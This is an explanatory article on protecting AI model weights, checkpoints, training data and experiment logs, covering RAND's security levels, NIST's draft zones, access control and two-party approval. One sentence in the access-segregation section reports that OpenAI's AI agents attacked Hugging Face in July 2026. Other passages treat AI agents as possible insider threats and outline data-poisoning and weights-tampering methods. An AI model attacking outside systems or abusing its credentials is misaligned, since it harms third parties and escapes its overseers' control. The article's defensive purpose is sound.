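# Securing the infrastructure that stores model weights, training data and experiment records

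## What is stored, where it is kept and what can go wrong

AI infrastructure security is the protection of the computers, networks and storage systems used to build and run AI models. Much of this work involves protecting files, including model weights, training datasets and experiment records such as configurations, metrics, logs, notebooks and evaluation results. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Developers and research groups keep these files on rented public clouds, private clouds, Kubernetes clusters and supercomputers, often on several at once, and each platform has its own access rules.

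### One project, from raw data to retirement

Suppose a developer trains a language model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights) on ten trillion tokens, the word fragments the model reads. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and a terabyte (TB) here means a trillion bytes.

| Step | What the project stores | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw web pages, documents, images, audio, video | Tens of TB for text, far more with video |
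| Preparation | Cleaned text and a tokenised copy | About 40 TB each |
| Training | Checkpoints | About 14 TB each |
| Training | Configurations, code versions, metrics, logs | Gigabytes |
| Evaluation | Test questions, the model's answers, scores | Gigabytes |
| Release | Final weights | 2 TB per copy |
| Service | Logs of prompts and responses | Grows with use |
| Backup and retirement | Further copies of any of the above | Same as the originals |

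The tokenised copy is the dataset after a program has replaced each token with a number. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, and many vocabularies are larger, so four bytes per token is a fair assumption. At that size, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 TB.

The final weights take 2 TB because each parameter takes two bytes (16 bits). A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, is much bigger, since the run has to be able to resume from it. Training typically computes with 16-bit weights but adds up the updates in a 32-bit master copy, because tiny changes would otherwise vanish in rounding. The usual optimizer, Adam (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), also keeps two running averages per parameter, called moments: one of the gradient and one of its square. In bytes per parameter:

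$$2 \text{ (weights)} + 4 \text{ (master copy)} + 4 + 4 \text{ (moments)} = 14$$

*TierCheck* (2026) gives a checkpoint size of 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters. The 16-byte figure that is also cited comes from *ZeRO* (2019) and describes memory during training, which includes two bytes per parameter for gradients that a checkpoint can leave out.

A checkpoint can take fewer than 14 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 bytes per parameter for Adam with 16-bit moments, so the same checkpoint would take about 8 TB, or 10 TB with a separate 16-bit copy of the weights. Dropping the moments altogether is a worse idea because, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), training can then resume with large spikes or noisy updates.

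Training runs save many checkpoints because machines fail. *BitSnap* (2025) reports two machine crashes a day while Meta trained its OPT model and eight a day for Llama 3.1. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 TB, so a run that saved one every hour and deleted none would add 336 TB a day. The experiments in *LayerCheck* (2026) used a 100 TB Lustre file system for models of up to about seven billion parameters. A checkpoint of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 98 GB at the same rate, while seven checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would nearly fill that file system.

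Each of these checkpoints contains two versions of the model's complete weights, and a thief needs only the 2 TB one. The late checkpoints are probably close to the finished model in quality, so a developer who locks the release folder but leaves the checkpoint directory open to every researcher has protected little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* therefore recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

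Training software also divides a checkpoint's state among the processors, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the result as many different objects spread over many files. With 1,000 processors, each would write about 14 GB. Access rules therefore have to cover whole directories, including any files the next save creates.

Experiment records need more protection than their small size suggests. A million-step run that writes a kilobyte of metrics per step produces only one gigabyte. But a configuration file of a few kilobytes may hold the data mixture and training settings that took months to find, and logs and notebooks sometimes contain access keys that someone pasted in and forgot.

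A model's weights are just as usable after it is retired from service. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued guidance on securing AI data. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* lists the guidance's ten practices, which include securely deleting training data from storage devices before reusing or disposing of them. The same reasoning applies to old checkpoints and to backups, which people forget more easily.

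### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. When weights leak, the loss is permanent because a developer can't recall a copied model the way it can replace a leaked password. A leaked dataset may expose patients' records or licensed text. A rival who reads the experiment records learns how the developer built the model and which attempts failed.

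Integrity means that nobody changes a file without authorisation. An attacker who alters weights could make a model misbehave on chosen inputs, and one who edits evaluation results could get a model past a release check. Attackers can also tamper with training data before it reaches the developer, and SC Media describes two methods from the guidance. In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over an expired web domain that a dataset still points to, so later downloads fetch different content. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot. Checksums, short fingerprints that change when a file changes, can catch the substituted web page if the dataset's curator recorded one at the start. They can't catch the Wikipedia edit, because the first checksum is computed from a snapshot that already contains it.

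Availability means that authorised users can get at a file when they need it. Losing checkpoints can mean repeating weeks of computing, losing a tokenised dataset means preparing it again, and losing logs leaves investigators with little evidence after a break-in. None of these losses requires an attacker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes hardware failures that occur daily and sometimes hourly in large AI data centres. It also discusses silent data corruption, an integrity failure in which a defective chip returns wrong results without an error message.

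These aims conflict. Every backup improves availability and adds one more copy to steal.

Some standards add traceability, the ability to establish how a model was made and who handled it. The European standards body ETSI includes it in TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

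### Who is asking, and what may they do

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. When a training job requests a dataset, the storage service first checks the job's credential and then looks up whether that identity may read it. An attacker with a stolen credential passes the first check and can then do anything that identity is permitted to do, so overly broad permissions make the theft more damaging.

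The control plane is the set of interfaces people use to create and configure resources and give users access to them. The data itself travels by a separate path. Someone who isn't allowed to read a file may still be allowed to change who can read it. Similarly, an engineer who can't open a storage volume can in effect read it if they can create a snapshot of it and attach that snapshot to another machine, and a review of file permissions alone would not reveal this.

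Tenants are users, teams or organisations that share infrastructure and that the operator must keep separate from each other. They may be two companies on one cloud or two research projects on one university cluster.

### The platforms and how they stack

In a public cloud, a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud rents out computing. The provider runs the buildings, the hardware and the control plane, and the customer decides which of its own people and programs get access. Large datasets and weights are usually kept in object storage, which stores each file as a named object that is accessed through a web interface.

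OpenStack is open-source software that lets an organisation run a similar cloud on its own machines. Separate services handle identity (Keystone), virtual machines (Nova), disk volumes (Cinder) and objects (Swift). The organisation no longer has to trust a provider's administrators, but it has to hire and supervise its own.

Kubernetes places and restarts containers, which are packaged programs that share the operating system of the machine they run on. A training or serving job runs as one or more pods, which are small groups of containers, and Kubernetes attaches storage and credentials to the pods. The machines have to be supplied separately.

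A high-performance computing (HPC) system, or supercomputer, connects many machines over a fast network to run large parallel calculations. Users log in to shared entry machines and submit jobs to a scheduler, commonly Slurm, which assigns the jobs to compute nodes. A parallel file system such as Lustre stores files across many servers so that thousands of nodes can read them at once.

In practice these systems are layers more than alternatives. Kubernetes often runs on virtual machines from OpenStack or a public cloud, while Slurm usually runs directly on physical machines ("bare metal"). If a pod writes a checkpoint to a Cinder volume, a Kubernetes administrator can typically start another pod that reads the volume. An OpenStack administrator can attach the volume to a different machine without touching Kubernetes, and the technicians who maintain the physical disks work at a still lower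 layer. Kubernetes permissions don't restrict people who administer the layers below, so each layer needs its own controls.

### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones, a scheme that works across these platforms and follows an architecture NIST had already drawn up for HPC. The access zone checks users, receives requests for the model and moves data in and out. The data storage zone holds the datasets. The computing zone, with its accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and fast networks, reads the data and writes checkpoints back to storage. The management zone holds the job scheduler, the identity service, the configuration tools and the monitoring, and an intruder there could probably reach the other three zones.

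The draft's main purpose is to find where AI data centres differ from HPC systems, so that NIST can build on its HPC overlay, an existing set of security controls for supercomputers. HPC storage centres on parallel file systems, whereas Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone of an AI data centre, with parallel file systems, local disks and databases for faster work. They attribute object storage's high performance to its having no files or directories and only two fundamental operations, PUT (write an object) and GET (read one). This description leaves out operations that matter for security. Real object stores also let callers list objects, delete them and change who has access, and a job that needs GET rarely needs any of those.

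AI data centres also exchange more data with the outside than HPC centres do. They take in external datasets, share models, answer queries from the public and retrieve documents while composing a response. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the access zone faces greater risk in an AI data centre than in an HPC centre. They recommend monitoring and logging at the data transfer nodes, the machines that move bulk data across the boundary, and note that some high-security sites may limit the transfer rate there.

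Operators may split a single accelerator among several customers. The draft describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators have to guard against hostile code from either. The claim that AI data centres have more tenants is the weakest of the comparisons, because academic supercomputers have long served many users at once and the draft gives no counts. Sharing chips among parties with valuable secrets and no common employer seems newer.

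The draft does not bind private companies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* also leaves buildings, power and cooling, and personnel to a separate project. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, raises the possibility that a final version will enter procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST's publication list shows no later edition in its entries up to 19 November 2026.

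### Five test cases

Whether a protection works depends on what the attacker already has. Five cases cover most of the ground.

A thief without an account may steal a disk from a server, a repair shipment or a pile of retired equipment. Encryption at rest protects well against this, provided that the key isn't on the same disk. A single drive from a large parallel file system probably holds only fragments of a checkpoint, but a backup drive may hold all of it.

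An attacker who steals a credential, such as a password, key or token, can use a real account without physical access to the hardware. The storage service will normally decrypt files for the attacker as it would for the account's owner. The damage then depends on how much the account can access and how soon the credential expires.

In a compromised job, a program that is authorized to access its data runs hostile code. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, through a malicious dependency named torchtriton. A training job must read its dataset and write its weights, so a defender can't deny it that access. The defender can block its access to other projects' files and restrict where it sends data.

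A malicious administrator can change permissions, copy volumes and perhaps erase the logs that record these actions. The administrator may be an employee, a contractor or someone at the cloud provider, and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents among possible insiders. Defences have to reduce the power of the role itself, for instance through two-party authorisation, which requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action before it takes effect.

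A state attacker can do all of this together and can wait. It can recruit the administrator, tamper with equipment before delivery and use unpublished software flaws. RAND's security levels rank protection partly by the capability of the state attackers it should withstand. An organisation defending against such an attacker has to assume that some controls will fail, and arrange the others so that a single failure doesn't give the attacker the weights.

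## Who might steal it and how strong protection should be

Those who might try to steal a model range from a hobbyist working for a weekend to a state assigning a thousand people for years. No developer has the resources to defend every system against a state, so each has to decide which attackers it means to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, provides a scale for making that decision.

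### RAND's attackers and security levels

The scale has five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker and anyone weaker. The levels are cumulative, so each row below adds to the measures in the rows above it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures added |
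|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, all keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access | Several people must approve sensitive actions, software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
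| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

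Confidential computing means processing the weights inside a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's operator should be unable to read. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because strong states stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about.

The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

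To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing that system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model's behaviour through queries (5)
- hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
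- physical access, from planted devices to an armed break-in (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

Many of these attack vectors are ordinary. For example, an attacker can bypass the main defenses by finding an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data, such as an open checkpoint directory.

Experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score estimates how likely a single operation is to complete that step against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector it addresses, then adjusted the placements in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals can probably ignore them.

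### How far to trust the levels

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured break-in rates for systems at each one. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to its conclusion), 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion because some feedback wasn't numerical.

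The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Better data will be hard to get, since RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

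Dan Lahav, one of the RAND authors, co-founded Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, according to the disclosure statement in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). His commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks on the expensive end of the scale, though not a reason to dismiss the scale.

The attacker grades are also becoming outdated, because they describe what people could do in 2024. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI now helps attackers find vulnerabilities and run attacks at larger scale. One person with $1,000 can probably do more today than OC1 describes.

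The scale still works well for finding gaps. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a developer with excellent software security but an unguarded server room is far from SL4.

### Insiders

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that encrypts its weights, manages its keys properly and passes an outside review can still lose the weights to one disgruntled researcher.

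The obvious way to reduce the risk of theft by employees is to let fewer of them read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute matters less if researchers use an interface that lets them run and study the model without copying its files.

Contractors and suppliers may have similar access with weaker supervision, and RAND lists vendors with access to information as an attack vector. Outsiders can also bribe or extort an employee, or get their own candidate hired. An insider of this kind combines OC3 access with a state's money, which makes them hard to place on a scale that grades the two separately.

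AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often using their own credentials. Guo and Tomlinson's draft treats them as possible insiders. CISA's insider-threat guide doesn't explicitly do so, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. In that article, the security chief of SailPoint, an identity-software company, argues that the guide should. He points out that defenders can hardly tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account when someone or something uses legitimate credentials.

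RAND's description of an insider fits AI agents badly. RAND describes someone with good access but far less skill and fewer resources than a professional team, whereas a capable agent may have both the access and the skill, and many copies of it can run at once. For now, the safest course is probably to give each agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials and to plan as if an attacker already controlled it.

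### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was found guilty of economic espionage and theft as an insider. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had already founded an AI company in China.

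The stolen trade secrets covered Google's TPU chips (its own AI accelerators), its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, all used to train and serve models. Prosecutors did not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding on the remaining theft counts to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient, according to NDTV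 Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

The theft took about a year of uploads and very little technical skill. In his August ruling, the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

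No boundary separated company files from an employee's personal account at the same cloud provider. A rule that blocked unfamiliar outside servers might not have helped, because the files went to one of Google's own services. A cap on upload volume wouldn't have helped either, because two thousand pages of text, at 5 kilobytes a page, come to only 10 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model occupies 2 TB, which is 200,000 times as much.

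Prosecutors also said that Ding had an intern use his badge several times while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office. Badge records show only that a badge was used, but comparing them with the locations of the badge holder's account logins could expose this trick.

### Do frontier weights need protection against states?

The case for very strong security has four commonly stated premises and one that tends to stay in the background:

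1. Frontier weights are costly to make.
2. They are cheap to copy.
3. A thief can run the model without its maker's safeguards.
4. Nobody can undo the theft.
5. Some of these models could do serious public harm, or give a state a serious advantage, in the wrong hands.

Most of the material in this section comes from RAND. Its security levels describe what it takes to stop an attacker, but how strong protection should be depends on which attackers a given model needs to be protected from, and RAND leaves that decision to others.

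RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These sums are a motive for stealing weights, but they don't justify SL5. A company with only its own investment at stake could compare the price of security with its expected loss and reasonably stop at SL3. The case for going further depends on the fifth premise, and RAND admits that assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society is a young field.

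A one-gigabit-per-second connection can move 2 TB in about four and a half hours, but an attacker can copy that quickly only after getting past any limits on outgoing data. RAND treats the size of frontier models as helping defenders, because terabytes are easier to notice and block than documents.

**Running the model.** A thief still needs chips. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running the finished model takes about two. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, processing $T$ tokens therefore costs this fraction of the training compute:

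$$\frac{2NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{3D}$$

If $D$ is ten trillion, a thief could process a trillion tokens for about 3% of the original training compute. Holding 2 TB of weights in memory would also take at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB each, which rules out a thief with a laptop but not a state. US restrictions limit China's access to advanced GPUs, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. A shortage of chips would limit how widely a state could use the model, but a small team of weapons designers or hackers wouldn't need to use it widely.

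RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. But stolen weights lose value as open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the most capable models. On that estimate, a thief who takes a model today gains about a four-month advantage, and a developer might doubt that preventing this is worth years of disruptive security work.

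This is probably the best objection to the argument, and it holds for older models. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model after its public release. The objection is weaker for the newest models. Four months could matter a lot if the model finds software flaws and defenders need that time to fix them. The lag may also be longer than average for dangerous skills. And an intruder who stays inside the network can avoid the lag by taking each new model as it appears. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

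Instead of stealing the weights, a rival could train an imitation on the model's answers, or steal the methods, as Ding did, and train its own model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods are harder to guard than weights because they can leak in a brief conversation. But someone with stolen methods still has to pay for training, and someone who copies a model through its answers has to get a great many queries past the developer's monitoring. Stealing the weights avoids both problems. Weights therefore still need protection, but a developer that spends its whole security budget on them leaves its design documents exposed.

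RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" to achieve and would probably take help from the national security community, though a standard for SL5 followed in 2026. Gekker and colleagues say that state threats exceed what any company can handle alone, and the leaders and experts they consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority. Spending on protection might seem wasted if a top state will get in regardless.

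That conclusion is too quick. By RAND's estimate, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer at SL4 would force a state to spend one of its few top-priority operations, and many targets won't be worth that. Reducing the odds of each attempt also helps when there are many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

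$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

This is 64% when $p$ is 5% and 18% when $p$ is 1%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures would be higher, but the lower $p$ would still be worth paying for.

So the argument is strongest for a developer's newest model, if its capabilities would be dangerous without safeguards. Even then, it supports protecting the model at SL4 now and working towards SL5 more clearly than it supports any claim to have reached SL5.

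### Smaller holders

Most research groups don't have weights that a state would want. Suppose a university group fine-tunes (trains further) an open-weight model on the records of 50,000 patients. Anyone can download the original weights, and the group could repeat the fine-tuning in days. But if the records leak, the patients can't get their privacy back, and the group may have broken the law.

RAND's levels cover weights but not training data, though the group can borrow the measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation may protect different assets at different levels. The records might get SL3-style protection, with read access for a short list of people, no copies on laptops and a second person's approval for any bulk export. SL1 measures would be enough for the downloaded model.

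The fine-tuned weights need an intermediate level of protection. Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data, so a thief might extract a few patients' details from the weights, but stealing the dataset would give them all 50,000 records.

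## Access segregation between people, programs and projects

Access segregation means dividing identities, permissions and systems so that access to one artefact does not give access to others. For example, an organisation can protect patient records more strictly than a downloaded model only if access to the model does not also give access to the records.

An organisation can have other kinds of security and still lack access segregation. If every researcher can read every checkpoint, a thief needs to compromise only one researcher's account to read them all, however good the authentication and the encryption at rest. Network isolation keeps outsiders off a cluster but doesn't separate the teams inside it. A RAND list of controls for model weights has separate entries for encryption, role-based restrictions and network segmentation.

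### Roles, attributes and the power to change them

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator assigns each user one or more roles, such as "evaluation researcher", and assigns permissions to the roles. NIST traces RBAC to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, in which users could get permissions only through roles. When someone changes jobs, the administrator replaces one role instead of finding and changing thousands of file permissions.

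However, a developer with 30 projects and four kinds of job on each needs 120 roles to keep the projects apart. A busy administrator may prefer to create four broad roles that cover every project.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) needs fewer rules. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as checking attributes of the requester, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes conditions such as the time, against a policy. One rule could then cover all 30 projects by allowing a read if the requester and the file belong to the same project, the file's label isn't "weights" and the requester's access hasn't expired. The labels are the weak point, because someone with access to the project who can relabel a checkpoint directory as "metrics" can open it without changing any permissions.

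Permission to edit access rules is more powerful than any permission those rules grant. An account that can't read any file but can edit the rules can grant itself access, copy the weights and restore the old rule. Some ordinary-looking rights also let an account gain access it wasn't given, such as adding members to a group, resetting a colleague's password or starting a job under another program's identity.

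Access segregation also covers who can edit the software that configures a cluster. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes limits on who can create, open or trigger the pipelines (automated programs that test and install changes) for its research infrastructure, because those pipelines can reach passwords and other secrets. Several people must approve a change before it is merged into the deployed version.

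A review of permissions has to follow chains of indirect access. Suppose an intern can edit a software package, a nightly job installs the latest version of that package, and the job can read checkpoints. The intern can then in effect read checkpoints without being on any access list for them.

### Four strengths of boundary

An organisation can separate two projects with anything from folder permissions to different buildings. Each boundary still leaves the projects sharing something, and an attacker who controls the shared part can cross the boundary.

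| Boundary | What the two sides still share | What an attacker must break or take over |
|---|---|---|
| Folder permission | The storage service and its administrators | The service's permission check, or an account that can edit permissions |
| Project or namespace | The control plane, and often the same machines | The control plane, or the operating system of a machine that runs both projects' jobs |
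| Separate account or cluster | Usually the login service and the deployment pipeline; in a cloud, also the provider | The login service, the pipeline or the provider's systems |
| Separate facility | Some staff, suppliers and any link for moving data | A person with access to both sites, a supplier or the link |

Folder permissions cost almost nothing. They probably fail most often because of mistakes, since one careless change to a parent folder can open everything below it. A project, or a namespace in Kubernetes, groups a team's jobs and accounts so an administrator can set rules for the whole team.

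Separate accounts or clusters each have their own access rules, so an error in one doesn't expose the others. Much of that benefit disappears if the same few administrators run them all from the same laptops.

RAND's higher security levels (SLs) put stricter limits on sharing infrastructure. At SL3, machines that hold weights or their keys must not run less-secure applications or serve other organisations. SL4 requires a physically separate setup, at least in its own room. RAND suspects a standard cloud service can't provide this.

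In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time).

Smaller groups can combine different kinds of boundary. The university group with the patient records, for example, could separate two students' logs with folder permissions and keep the records in a separate account.

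### Five identities on one project

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model gives each of five identities only the access its tasks require. In the last column, "use" means that an identity can have the key management service unlock its files but can't export the master key.

| Identity | Raw data | Checkpoints | Released weights | Experiment logs | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, add | None | None | Own pipeline's only | Use, for raw data |
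| Training job | None (reads the tokenised copy) | Read and write, own run only | None | Add | Use, for own run |
| Evaluation researcher | None | Queries through a service | Queries through a service | Read, add results | None |
| Inference service | None | None | Read one version | Add service logs | Use, for that version |
| Storage administrator | Move or delete encrypted files | Same | Same | Same | None |

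None of the five can write to the released weights. A separate release job does that, after approval.

A thief who takes over a data engineer's account can copy the raw data, including any licensed text or personal information. The thief can also add poisoned documents, which could affect the next model even though the account cannot open weights files. Because the account can add data but not change existing data, the team can compare a suspect dataset with an earlier version.

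A training job has to read its own checkpoints to resume after a crash, so someone who stole its credential could read the complete weights of the model in training, and could also corrupt them. The credential doesn't give access to other runs, the raw data or the released model.

A thief with an evaluation researcher's access can steal test questions, answers and scores, query the model, and add false results. If the developer had given the researcher read access to the weights for convenience, the thief would have those too.

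**Inference service.** The thief gets the released weights. An intruder inside the running service would also see users' prompts as they arrived.

**Storage administrator.** The thief can copy only encrypted files but can delete all of them, so the backups need a different administrator. The files stay unreadable only while this role has no access to the keys (the "None" under keys), and an administrator who can edit the key service's access rules can grant that access.

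Only two programs, the training job and the inference service, can read weights. Programs can renew their access automatically, so the developer can give them credentials that expire every hour instead of the long-lived keys that people tend to paste into configuration files.

### Credentials for programs

A workload identity is a short-lived credential issued to a running program. When the scheduler starts a training job, the platform issues a signed token that identifies the job and its project and includes an expiry time. The job presents the token to the storage service, which checks the signature and expiry time, then looks up what that job may read. The job gets a new token before the old one expires. Nobody has to store a password, and a token left in an old log no longer works.

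Short-lived tokens aren't enough to protect the weights. In one hour, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 TB, more than twice the size of the weights. The storage service should therefore also reject tokens that arrive from outside the job's network. An attacker who controls the job will keep receiving fresh tokens, and anyone who can submit jobs under the job's identity has all of that identity's permissions.

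### One request to copy a checkpoint

When someone has a good reason to need unusual access, just-in-time access gives them the permission for that task and removes it afterwards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as giving access only to individuals who need it and only for as long as they need it. OpenAI built a service for this called AccessManager, which sends each request to designated approvers. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them.

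Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) sets out a common version of the role model, which Ott notes includes static and dynamic forms of this rule. Under a static rule, nobody can hold two conflicting roles, such as storage administrator and key administrator. Under a dynamic rule, an engineer may hold both the requester and approver roles but can't use them in the same session. The engineer could still log out, log in again and approve their own request, so the approval system also has to check that the requester and approver are different people.

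Two-party authorisation applies the same idea to a single action by requiring a second person to approve it. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a 14 TB checkpoint to another cluster, where a team will continue the training, would first need someone else's approval.

1. The engineer files a request that names the checkpoint, its checksum, the destination, the reason and a time limit. The copy takes a little over three hours at ten gigabits per second, so the limit is four hours.
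2. The access service checks the request against policy. It refuses at once if the engineer isn't on the project or the destination isn't an approved store.
3. The model's owner confirms that the team needs the copy, and the head of security confirms that the destination is equally well protected. If the engineer edits the request afterwards, both approvals lapse.
4. The access service issues a workload identity to a transfer job, which can read that checkpoint and write to that destination. The engineer's own account gains no permission to read the files.
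5. The transfer job copies the files and compares checksums. Each step goes into a log that neither the engineer nor the approvers can edit.
6. The permission expires, and the access service adds the new copy to an inventory with an owner and a deletion date.

One approver would satisfy the basic rule, but at SL3 RAND asks that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy of the full weights. It also asks that no more than 20 people be able to make copies.

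In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. These controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Requiring a second approver stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate, so how well it works depends on the attacker. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's policy as excluding "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the scope of these protections. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

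A more common problem is that an approver who gets 40 requests a day will stop reading them. The approval rule therefore works best for actions rare enough that the approver can read each request carefully.

An attacker could also steal two accounts and use the second to approve a request from the first. At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to weights, so that an attacker can't propose and approve a change while everyone is asleep. At SL3, RAND also warns against ways to bypass approval, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files that the approval tool is supposed to protect.

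### Emergencies and departures

If the login service fails, the people who could repair the cluster may be unable to log in or approve anything. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency or "break-glass" account that works without the login service. A sensible arrangement is to split the account's credential between two people, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses the account, and replace the credential afterwards. The alarm has to reach someone who can't use that account to switch it off.

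At SL5, by contrast, RAND bars any alternative way to reach or recover the keys. A developer that loses its keys then loses the weights they protect. That may be acceptable for a model that a state would spend a fortune to steal, but few university groups would risk their only dataset this way.

When someone leaves, disabling their login may not end their access. Tokens they already have may stay valid for hours, keys they created may keep working, and scheduled jobs may still run under their name. Administrators also have to revoke the tokens and keys and move the jobs to workload identities.

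When people change teams, their accounts stay open and old permissions can accumulate unnoticed. Access grants that expire remove those permissions without anyone having to remember them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a dedicated team at Google DeepMind that continuously monitors who has access to which infrastructure and how they use it, partly to find access it can remove.

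Closing accounts promptly does nothing about files that someone copied earlier, as Linwei Ding did for about a year at Google.

### When a researcher needs the activations

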